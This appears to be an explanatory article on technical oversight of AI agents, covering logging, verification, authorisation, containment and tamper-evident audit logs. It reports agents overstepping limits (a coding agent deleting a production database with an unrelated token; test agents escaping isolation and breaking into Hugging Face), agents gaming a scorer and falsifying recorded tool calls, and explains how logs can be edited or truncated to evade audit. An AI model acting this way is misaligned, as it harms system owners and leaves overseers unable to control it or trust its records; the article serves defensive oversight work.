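# Technical oversight of autonomous software agents: logging, verification, authorisation and containment

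## What it means to oversee a software agent, and the four levels

A software agent is a language model together with the software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools. It can change files, run programs, query databases, send messages and spend money. Technical oversight means using systems outside the model to find out what an agent did and to limit what it can do. These systems work at four levels. Logging records the agent's actions. Verification establishes which agent acted and whether it followed a policy. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, and containment limits what it can reach.

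Computer scientists had worked out the basic rules for permissions and isolation by the 1970s, for computers that many people shared. Engineers now apply those rules to agents built on language models, whose next steps nobody specified in advance.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. Running it in a loop with tools turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user gives an instruction. The harness, the program that runs the model and connects it to tools, puts the instruction into a prompt with a list of the available tools and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an operation such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the operation, adds the output to the prompt and sends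 the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a one-line request to fix failing tests. In response, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

The gap between the request and its execution matters most for oversight. The model cannot delete a file itself; it can only output a request for the deletion, which another program must carry out. A component between the two can record the tool call or refuse it. However, one call may read a single line of a file, and another may start a script that changes thousands of files, so a complete list of tool calls does not always show every effect.

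Checking a chatbot's answers or reading a program's code before running it are familiar forms of oversight, but both are inadequate for agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that a chatbot deals only with its user, while an agent acts directly on the world, for instance on a flight-booking site. A chatbot's user can read an answer before acting on it. With a coding agent, as Bolin notes, the main output is often the code it has already changed, and the closing message may be a single line saying the work is done. Chan and colleagues also observe that an agent, unlike ordinary software, can adapt to instructions that leave much of the task unspecified. That flexibility is why people want agents, but it also means that a reviewer cannot tell which actions to expect from reading the program beforehand.

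People cannot always undo an agent's actions afterwards. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that these snapshots do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

### Systems outside the agent

One way to make an agent safer is to change the agent itself, by training the model differently or giving it better instructions. Chan and colleagues call this system-level intervention. They contrast it with agent infrastructure, the technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with its environment and what effects it has there. They compare system-level intervention to driver training, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that affect whoever is driving. They regard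 the two approaches as complementary.

An incident at PocketOS, which sells software to rental companies, illustrates why instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the founder's account. In 2026 the company's coding agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud host, that held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The founder had created the token for managing web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands in the version-control system git unless the user asked for them. Railway's interface did not require confirmation before the deletion.

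Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that security rules in a prompt do not work as enforceable controls. That seems right, although this is a single case, told mostly in the words of the injured party, and reports of the damage conflict. Financial Express reports that the founder later confirmed the recovery of the data, while Techzine reports that some of it could not be fully recovered. The agent also wrote a confession, but that text is itself model output, so an investigator needs a record from another source to establish which call deleted the volume and whose token it used.

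Chan and colleagues give agent infrastructure three functions:

- **Attribution** ties actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties. It includes linking an agent to a legal person who can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner.
- **Interaction** covers the ways in which agents deal with everyone else. One example is an oversight layer, which combines monitoring that detects when someone should step in with an interface for doing so.
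- **Response** means detecting harmful actions and remedying them, through incident reports and through rollbacks that undo what the agent did.

The functions differ in how much cooperation they need. A company can install an oversight layer or a rollback tool and benefit from it without anyone else's cooperation, whereas an identifier for agents helps only if other parties recognise it. Rollbacks cannot undo physical harm, and Chan and colleagues worry that an easy undo would weaken the incentive to watch the agent properly.

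This scheme suits an economy of agents that trade and negotiate with one another better than it suits a single agent inside one company. None of the nine kinds of infrastructure in their catalogue is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts the files, network and credentials an agent can reach. An earlier proposal by the same group, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises, included identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, which are closer to everyday operations.

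### Four levels around one agent

The table sorts the mechanisms an organisation can place around its own agent. The last column matters as much as the others, because each mechanism is itself software that can fail.

| Level | Question it answers | When it acts | What people can investigate | What people can prevent | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | What did the agent do? | During the action, for use afterwards | The order of tool calls, with their inputs and results | Nothing directly, though a live alert can prompt someone to step in | The program that writes the log and the system that stores it |
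| Verification | Which agent acted, in what configuration, and did it keep to the policy? | Before the action for identity and configuration; afterwards for conduct | Whether the running agent matches the documented one, and whether a claim about its conduct holds | Use of a service by an unknown or altered agent, if the service refuses it | The issuer of identities, and whoever produced the records |
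| Authorisation | May this agent do this, to this resource, now? | Before each action, and during a task if someone withdraws permission | Who gave permission, and for what | Actions outside the permission | The server that issues permissions and the component that can stop a call |
| Containment | What can the agent reach at all? | From before the agent starts until it stops | How far the damage could have spread | Contact with anything outside the sandbox | The host system that enforces the isolation |

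Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customer records more than seven years old. Before the agent starts, containment determines whether its sandbox can reach the production database or only a copy. When the agent requests the deletion, an enforcement point, the component that can stop a tool call, checks the command against the agent's permission, which covers only deleting records older than the cut-off date from this one table. The enforcement point refuses a command that lacks the date condition. Even a correct command might have to wait, since *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classes deletions as high-consequence actions that need fresh approval from the owner of the resource. Verification lets the database confirm that the request comes from the agent the company deployed, and later lets an auditor check that every deleted record was old enough. The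 log contains the command, the time, the number of records and the principal, meaning the person, organisation or program whose authority the action used. If the agent has deleted the wrong records, the log helps people work out what is missing, but restoring the data requires a backup that the agent could not reach.

Authorisation and containment both rely on two old rules of computer security. Least privilege gives every program and user only the access the job requires, which limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

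Agents make both rules harder to follow. The PocketOS token broke the first because it granted far more power than managing web domains required. The second can lapse without anyone making a mistake. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own guardrails. An operator therefore has reason to ask which tools the sandbox covers when a product is described as "sandboxed".

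*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes a principle of least agency, which restricts what an agent may decide and specifies who must verify a decision before the agent commits to it. The agent in the example needs permission to delete old records, but even a narrow permission can leave open whether the agent should be the one to decide that a record with a missing date counts as old.

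### Other ways to divide the subject

The four levels are not a standard classification, nor are they ranked from weak to strong, so an organisation can have excellent logs and no sandbox. The nearest older grouping comes from general computer security. MIT's course notes *Architecting a secure system* (2023) describe a host that isolates a system's components from one another and, for every request that crosses a boundary, authenticates the requester, authorises the request and keeps an audit record. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* defines authentication as determining who is responsible for a request.

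For agents, verification has to cover configuration as well as identity, because the same agent, under the same name, can run tomorrow with another model or an extra tool. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires the claim that the deployed agent is the documented one to be backed by run records that identify the model, the versions of the tool descriptions and the controls in force.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, divide the field by time instead. In "detect", analysts scan code and configuration before deployment for gaps such as an email tool that leaves no log, though most people would expect the word to mean catching an agent in the act. In "enforce", a component intercepts each action while the agent runs, applies the policy and writes a record. "Recover" means reconstructing events afterwards from whatever evidence survives.

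Nian and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent at a single moment is not enough, because each moment gives access to different information. A scan of the code cannot establish what the agent will do, a runtime component covers only the actions that pass through it, and investigators cannot restore a detail that nobody recorded. This reasoning seems right, and it shows that logging and authorisation are more closely linked than the four levels suggest. The table separates them, but Nian and colleagues put both under "enforce", since the component that decides whether a call may run is also well placed to record the call and the decision. Their five conditions for a sound audit, which concern what that record contains and whether it can be trusted, depend heavily on this arrangement.

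*Secure Agent Environment*, from the vendor Teleport, describes a third arrangement, a stack with sandboxing at the bottom, then identity, then access controls, and audit at the top. It claims that each layer requires the one below. It argues that without a sandbox, an agent can pick up stray credentials and open network connections that bypass every check on its identity. Access controls need an identity to attach permissions to. Audit comes last because the components that enforce access already have the agent's identity and the operation it is attempting, so they only have to record them.

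Teleport sells a product based on this plan, but the PocketOS case supports the first step of the argument, since carefully limiting the agent's own permissions would not have stopped a call it made with another token. The claim about audit is too strong. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, which is useful for tracing errors with or without a sandbox. The sandbox adds some protection for the file, since an agent that can run any command the user can run may also be able to edit its own log. MIT's notes recommend storing audit logs in a separate container from the application.

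Practitioners divide the controls in yet other ways. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) recommends sandboxing, fine-grained access control, and logging with monitoring, and lists cleaning inputs and outputs where verification might otherwise appear. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts controls by location, from the model and its tools through the harness to the surrounding environment, and adds a layer for multi-agent systems. It argues for testing the layers together because controls at different layers catch different failures.

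### Oversight and control

People use the word "oversight" loosely. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the event. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often finds them, repairs them or changes the incentives that led to them. On these definitions, containment and authorisation are control, and an auditor who reads last month's log is exercising oversight. Verification is control when a service uses it to turn away an unknown agent, and oversight when someone uses it to check an old claim.

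The distinction matters because, as Manheim and Homewood argue, oversight cannot prevent anything without a means of control. An alarm about a strange pattern of deletions helps only if the person who receives it can stop the agent, understands what is happening and has time to act, and nine seconds is not much time. Even at a slower pace, they think real-time human review of a language model's code changes is not meaningful, because the developers themselves often do not understand what a change will do.

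Other definitions of oversight include the power to intervene. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines oversight as keeping agent activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. This wider definition covers all four levels and is more useful for agents, provided that people can actually intervene. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* ties the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act to two technical requirements that a consent screen at the start of a task does not meet: a way to withdraw permission that takes effect mid-task, and an enforcement point that can stop a call.

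## Logging: what is recorded and what investigators can reconstruct

Suppose an agent that deletes old customer records has run every night for months when a customer complains that a recent account has vanished. The model retains no information from the run. Investigators have the current database, perhaps a backup, and the log. How much they can reconstruct depends on which events engineers chose to record months earlier, and in how much detail.

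### One tool call in the log

A well-designed harness writes two log entries for each tool call. In the format proposed in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), the first entry contains the tool's name and arguments, the second contains the result, and both carry the same call identifier. Separate entries are useful because a call can start and never return. If a call to delete a file has only a first entry, investigators know that the agent requested the deletion but can't tell from the log whether it happened. Both authors work at the software company JFrog. Their paper describes a design and doesn't report on its use.

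The table shows what the two entries for one deletion might contain between them. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | Records agent, session 4471, started by session 4460 | Which run made the call |
| Harness and model | Harness version, model requested, model that actually answered | Whether an update explains a change in behaviour |
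| Principal | The data-retention manager | Whose authority the agent used |
| Tool and arguments | Delete from the customer table, with the cut-off date | What the agent asked for |
| Result | 1,204 rows deleted | Whether the deletion happened, and its size |
| Time | 02:14:07 UTC | The order of events |
| Permission used | Approval 31, second use | Whether anyone allowed this particular call |
| Correlation identifier | Trace 9f2c, call 17 | The matching entry in the database's own log |

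An investigator would notice the "second use" in the permission row. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends counting how many times an agent has acted on each approval, because an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash can carry out the same action several times under one human approval. If the log listed the approval without the count, both deletions would look authorised.

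### Linking calls into a trace

Investigators usually need the surrounding calls to explain any one call. A trace groups all the entries from one piece of work under a common identifier and arranges them as a tree. Each entry, called a span, covers one operation and includes its start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of data, includes conventions for generative AI. A second standard, W3C Trace Context, defines a header that carries the identifiers with the request when the harness calls another service, so that service's own entry can join the same tree. If the agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's calls appear below the handover in the tree.

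The tree shows which component called which, but it may not show on whose authority. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out that an ordinary trace may contain every call and still not let anyone reconstruct which calls ran under a particular delegation. If two managers request clean-ups on the same night, one of closed accounts and one of duplicates, and the main agent passes both jobs to the same sub-agent, all the deletions appear under that sub-agent. To tell which deletions belong to which request, an investigator needs a delegation identifier on every entry. Sharma and Shah propose this in their architecture but have not tested it.

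Important events also happen between tool calls. When a conversation grows too long for the prompt, the harness condenses the older part into a summary, which is called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If the manager had told the agent to leave disputed accounts alone, that instruction might have been lost in a summary hours before the deletion. A log of tool calls alone would include an ordinary deletion but not the lost instruction. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to record what each compaction kept and dropped. They say the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI have no field for this, or for whether a piece of text came from a trusted source.

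### Debugging traces and audit records

Developers use traces mainly to find errors and slow steps. For that purpose, they can keep a small sample of runs and delete it after a few weeks, because important bugs will recur. An auditor must examine one particular run, perhaps a year later, and may have no reason to trust the team that kept the log.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical events with an organisation's decisions, such as who approved a release and who waived a requirement. Tools for tracking machine-learning experiments record data, code versions and test scores in detail, but usually omit those decisions. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and reviewers need to know which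 model version was live that day, which prompt templates it used and who had approved them. In many companies, according to the paper, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

Nian and colleagues object that this scheme covers a model's training, release and monitoring but leaves out the retries, handovers and tool calls of an agent at work. The objection is fair, but someone investigating the missing account needs both kinds of record, because the call log contains the deletion and only the release record contains the name of the person who allowed this version of the agent to access the production database.

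Investigators also tend to start from the damage and work backwards, and many logs make that difficult. The history of a code repository lists each change and its author, but not the agent session, model or tools behind the change. Kainan and Hershman propose generating a signed statement at each commit that lists every session that contributed to the code. The same idea would help with the customer database, where investigators start from a missing row.

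### Five conditions for an audit

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor should be able to conclude that a particular action, in its context, complied with or violated a particular policy, that a particular party was responsible, and that the evidence is trustworthy. They derive five conditions on the log from the parts of this verdict.

The paper's example is an agent that looks up customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Action recoverability requires the log to record every action that matters in enough detail to reconstruct it, so the entry for the database query must include both the query text and the data returned. Lifecycle coverage requires the log to also record what happened around the action. For example, a policy check might have blocked the first version of the email, after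 which the agent reworded it and a person approved the second version. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot distinguish a run in which nothing was blocked from one in which the agent found a way round the check.

Policy checkability means that the log contains the facts a rule refers to, such as whether someone approved an email. Responsibility attribution requires a record of the whole chain from the service that acted back to the person who set the task, including any outside add-on the agent chose while running. Evidence integrity is how well the log is protected against unnoticed changes. Nian and colleagues grade it from a freely editable file up to signed entries joined in a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before.

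They keep these five separate mainly because any one can fail while the other four appear to hold. They concede that they have no formal proof that five are enough. Their evidence that current agents fall short is indirect, because it comes from a scan that did not measure logging. The scan covered six well-known open-source agent projects and produced 617 security findings, 64% of them tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model. This indicates careless engineering, and careless engineers probably keep poor logs.

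### Measuring a log

Nian and colleagues also define measures for the conditions, which a constructed example can illustrate. Suppose the company stages a test run of its deletion agent and observes it from outside, so that it knows what happened. The run has 20 steps, all relevant to company policy. They fall into eight phases, each a stretch of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as looking up accounts or waiting for approval.

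The log contains 16 of the 20 steps. Investigators need five fields to reconstruct a step: the tool, arguments, result, time and caller. Twelve of the entries have all five, and the other four have only the tool and the time. The four missing steps make up two whole phases: a three-step first attempt, which was refused, and a one-step approval.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | Relevant actions in the log ÷ relevant actions that occurred | 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80 |
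| Record fidelity | Average share of the needed fields, over the actions in the log | (12 × 1 + 4 × 0.4) ÷ 16 = 0.85 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases visible in the log ÷ phases that occurred | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| Gap burden | Total steps (or time) in the phases missing from the log | 3 + 1 = 4 steps |

Fidelity is an average over recorded actions only, so a worse log can score higher. If the harness had omitted its four thin entries, fidelity would rise from 0.85 to 1, while coverage would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. Phase coverage also needs a second measure alongside it because, as Nian and colleagues note, a log with 90% of its phases may lack a single step or a thousand.

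All these measures give every action equal weight. In this run, the missing 20% consists of the refusal and the approval, which an auditor would want to see first, even though a manager might accept 80% coverage. Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to set its own thresholds and give no guidance on how to do so.

The measures also work better in staged tests than after an accident, because outside a staged test nobody knows how many actions took place and so cannot calculate what share of them the log contains. Nian and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that phase coverage alone does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that the system failed to record. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity.

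### One missing field

If the company's log instead recorded all five fields for each of the 20 steps, coverage and fidelity would both be 1. The policy requires the database's owner to approve every deletion beforehand. The log would show that the agent asked for approval and that someone granted it, but not who, because the format has no field for the approver.

Nian and colleagues treat policies as rules that a machine can check, each of which depends on a set of fields. They prove that an auditor cannot decide whether a run complied with a rule if any of those fields is missing from all the log entries that bear on the rule. The result is then "undecidable" instead of "comply" or "violate".

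The authors admit that this is not a deep result, but it limits what an auditor can check. If four of a company's ten policies depend on the approver's identity, the auditor can check only the other six, even with a million more entries in the same format. Record fidelity does not expose this gap because it counts only the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect, and deleting a row has the same effect whoever approved it.

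Adding the field to the format helps only if the harness fills it in. If it does so for one deletion out of nine, the other eight remain unresolved. Some rules also cannot be reduced to fields. Nian and colleagues give the example of a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer, where someone has to judge compliance from the text itself.

Existing logs have gaps that limit what can be checked afterwards. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which researchers replayed old agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never timestamps, so the checker could not apply rules about the order of events and could only flag risky types of action. Generic rules caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

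### Finding the step that caused a failure

Even with a complete log, investigators still have to find the step that caused the failure, which may come before the step that did the damage. For example, an agent might delete a recent account because it misread a date format forty steps earlier.

Automatic methods have done badly at identifying the step that caused a failure. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from multi-agent systems, the best of the first three methods identified the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. Models that can read very long inputs also performed poorly on TRAIL, a set of traces in which people had marked the errors. A study of software patches that passed their tests but contained security holes found that the hole rarely originated in the step that edited the code. The study's judges agreed more often on the type of origin than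 on the exact step, and least often when the trace contained only the final file.

DeFA, a more recent method, works backwards through a graph of the dependencies between events, and it had the highest accuracy of the methods compared on Who&When. It has to infer those dependencies because ordinary logs do not record them.

Shah and Kathrotia tested a harness that does record them. They ran 120 tasks, each with a deliberate fault, covering six kinds of fault with 20 tasks each. They then searched backwards from each failure for the exact step responsible. The search found that step in 10.8% of runs using OpenTelemetry spans, 16.7% using a log of tool calls alone, and 98.3% using their own fuller records. That last figure fell to 48.3% when they removed the fields that link each piece of text to its source.

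The 98.3% figure is weak evidence about everyday failures, because the authors wrote the logging software and chose the faults that its records should reveal. The drop to 48.3% is more useful because it suggests that engineers who can add only a few fields should start with the ones that record where each input came from.

### Recovering authorship when the log is gone

Sometimes no usable log survives, and text copied from agents into a report or support ticket does not show which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues describe a method for recovering authorship from the text alone. As each agent writes, the system uses a secret key to slightly shift its choice of tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text. An auditor with the keys can later look for the resulting patterns and estimate where one agent's contribution ends and the next begins.

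In tests with four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, the method attributed tokens with an accuracy of 0.818–0.867. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, they reported "agent-level attribution" of 21.51–24.45%, against 0–4.17% for the methods they compared it with. The two results are labelled differently, so the gap between them can't be read as a simple drop in accuracy. The second result is still low, since picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17–25% of the time. The measure is probably stricter than a single pick, because the other methods scored near zero, but the result is still too weak a basis for assigning blame.

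The operator must also install the method before the agents write anything. It can suggest which agent wrote a passage, but not whether a policy allowed the action behind it. Nian and colleagues tested it on missing labels, shuffled boundaries and redacted text, but they leave open how well it would work if someone deliberately tried to erase the signal.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigations that followed are a good test of what investigators can establish from logs, because each company held its own records and outside researchers later examined one of the two sets.

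The first signs date from May, about two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository on 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team observed an agent using this improvised message board, and also saw instances of internet access that OpenAI did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym that were also using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to a serious compromise of the repository. They took it offline and preserved its storage, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. Although an internal team and responders had already seen the message board, the leaders responsible for incident response did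 not at that time know of it or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after a further alert. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. The match therefore depended on details that a sparse log format could easily omit.

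Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the agents' logs on a code sandbox they had used. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face inferred from these actions that the agent attacked to steal the solutions to its test.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, could also read the agents' recorded reasoning, and they came to a different view. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to make a false success look genuine. Hugging Face's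 list of actions fitted either explanation, but the researchers had reasoning from over a thousand runs, written while the agents were acting. This reasoning is model output, so it is imperfect evidence of motive.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's run. They established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate all of these agents from one another. METR published the findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

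The logs caused some of that delay. The first datasets were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied broader ones after the researchers pointed out the gaps. The final set still lacked a small fraction of the activity. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents' model usage cost about $400,000.

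At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained tool calls whose recorded command was not the one that had run. In one, the agent appears to print the word "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small trials, and the agents' preparations were visible earlier in the same transcripts, but they could not rule out having missed subtler cases. An entry falsified in this way has every field filled in, so it would still get full marks for coverage and fidelity.

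### A late notification in Australia

Records help the injured party only after someone tells it what they contain. According to an opinion column in Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The agency concerned, Services Australia, was not notified until 10 September.

Those 84 days may include both the time taken to notice the access and the time taken to report it. Better alerts would speed up detection, while faster reporting depends on a duty to notify and a person responsible for doing so. The column contrasts the case with an evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, where monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system and staff contained the incident within an hour.

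### Storage, privacy and the law

Text records take up little space. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes each, so a run with a thousand of them produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. The records are small because they contain hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text, while the text itself is in a separate store that needs its own space. Most kinds of record took between 12 and 22 millionths of a second to write. Screenshots take up much more space, at hundreds of megabytes or more per thousand steps. An agent that operates a web page may still need them, because nobody can retrieve a screen once it has changed.

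Privacy is a harder problem than storage. If the harness logs the full result of every query, the deletion agent's log will contain the customer details that the agent was supposed to remove. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes. The log would then list no names, but an investigator with the key could still check whether a particular customer's record was deleted. Nobody can judge from a hash whether an email disclosed too much, however, so the full text has to be kept somewhere, preferably encrypted or under restricted access. If an agent has saved part of a conversation to its long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep that part of the history for as long as the memory exists, which may be a long time.

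Nian and colleagues accept that detailed audit records can conflict with data-minimisation rules such as those in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They list redaction and selective recording among the possible solutions, but do not show which would leave a log good enough for an audit.

By contrast, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging once the Act's duties for those systems apply. According to Ojewale and colleagues, the logs must allow regulators to verify that a system operated in line with its intended purpose and the obligations that apply to it. They also see a gap between such general requirements and the specific records an organisation would need. For example, a provider could log every event automatically but not record who approved an action, which would leave a regulator unable to check a rule about approval.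 To avoid that, the provider would have to work out which fields each of its obligations requires before the system goes into use.

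## Protecting the log against changes and omissions

Even a log with every field filled in is poor evidence if the agent can edit it, and many agents can. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar agents. They report that most agents of this type keep their log in a simple text file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite.

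The researchers also tried tampering with the agents' logs. They installed each agent in its own virtual machine, kept to the recommended settings where they could, and restored a clean copy before every attempt. The attacker could only send the agent messages through a chat channel. Within three attempts per agent, log tampering succeeded on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw and failed on Nanobot. Neither rewriting OpenClaw mainly for security, as IronClaw does, nor running it inside a sandbox, as NemoClaw does, was enough to protect the log.

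### Append-only storage, hash chains and signatures

Nian and colleagues rate evidence integrity on a four-level scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered cryptographic protection or any other way to detect tampering.

Append-only storage lets programs add new entries but not change or delete old ones. Linux has a file setting for this, and a database can give the logging program permission to insert rows but not to update or delete them. But whoever administers the system can lift the restriction. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, an outsider reading an append-only log still has to trust the organisation that runs it.

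A hash chain doesn't prevent changes but can make them visible. The fingerprints come from a hash function, H, and are 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256, whatever the length of the text. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint. The program computes each entry's fingerprint from the previous fingerprint and the new entry:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) ∥ e_i)`

Here e_i is the entry at position i, h_i is its fingerprint, and ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for keeping evidence of agent runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on timestamping documents.

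Suppose the agent that deletes old customer records writes four entries one night. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to two characters.

| Entry | Content | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after editing entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent finds 1,204 accounts past the cut-off date | 7b | 7b |
| 2 | Owner approves the deletion of 1,204 accounts | c4 | c4 |
| 3 | Agent deletes 1,310 rows (edited to 1,204) | 19 | 52 |
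| 4 | Routine check finds 106 recent accounts missing | e0 | 8d |

If someone changes 1,310 to 1,204 in the third entry, an auditor who recalculates the entry's fingerprint will get 52 instead of the logged 19 and know that something is wrong. But the hash function is public, so someone more careful can also replace 19 with 52, recalculate the fourth fingerprint from it and replace e0 with 8d, which makes the whole chain valid again.

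Removing entries from the end is even easier. If someone deletes the fourth entry from the original log, they don't have to recalculate anything, because the first three fingerprints don't depend on it. The auditor receives a valid chain of three entries that doesn't mention the missing accounts.

Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The logging program signs each fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can write to the file but lacks the private key can no longer recalculate the chain. The shortened log would still pass the check, though, because its three remaining signatures are genuine.

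Signatures also offer little protection against the person who holds the key. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe their company's signed log and concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier export of the log could prove the change. This is a weakness in the four-level scale, because a log signed by its own operator can reach the top level.

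### Checkpoints held by another party

A checkpoint fixes both problems in the example. Soon after the agent finishes, the company sends an outside party a note recording that the log has four entries and ends in e0. The edited log ends in 8d, and the shortened one has three entries and ends in 19, so neither matches the note. A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it, so if the company sends one every hour, someone who controls the log and the key can still rewrite up to an hour of entries.

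Some designs use a timestamping service to protect the log. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks and logs agents' tool calls, periodically computes a fingerprint over a batch of entries and has an outside service sign it with the time. The signature proves that the fingerprint existed by then. But an operator that holds the only copies of the timestamps could present last week's and claim that the log ended there. Someone else therefore needs copies too, or at least needs to know when the next timestamp is due.

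An operator might also keep two versions of the log, one for the regulator and one for customers, and give each audience checkpoints that match its version. The designers of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, identified this risk, known as a split view. *NovaFabric* adopts a remedy from later research, in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. The operator can then keep two versions only if the witnesses sign both.

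### Merkle trees

To confirm that the first of a million entries belongs to a hash chain, an auditor with only the latest checkpoint has to obtain and hash all the entries after it. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter.

The program hashes each of the four entries above, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair. It then joins the two results and hashes them into a single fingerprint called the root, which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies that entry, the fingerprint of the fourth, and the combined fingerprint of the first two. The auditor hashes the third entry, joins the result with the fourth's fingerprint and hashes the pair, then joins that with the combined fingerprint of the first two, hashes again and compares the result with the root.

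Checking that one entry is in a log of four requires two supplied fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries requires 20, which total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. This list of fingerprints is called an inclusion proof. It also lets the operator show an auditor one entry without disclosing the others, which helps when the others contain customer data.

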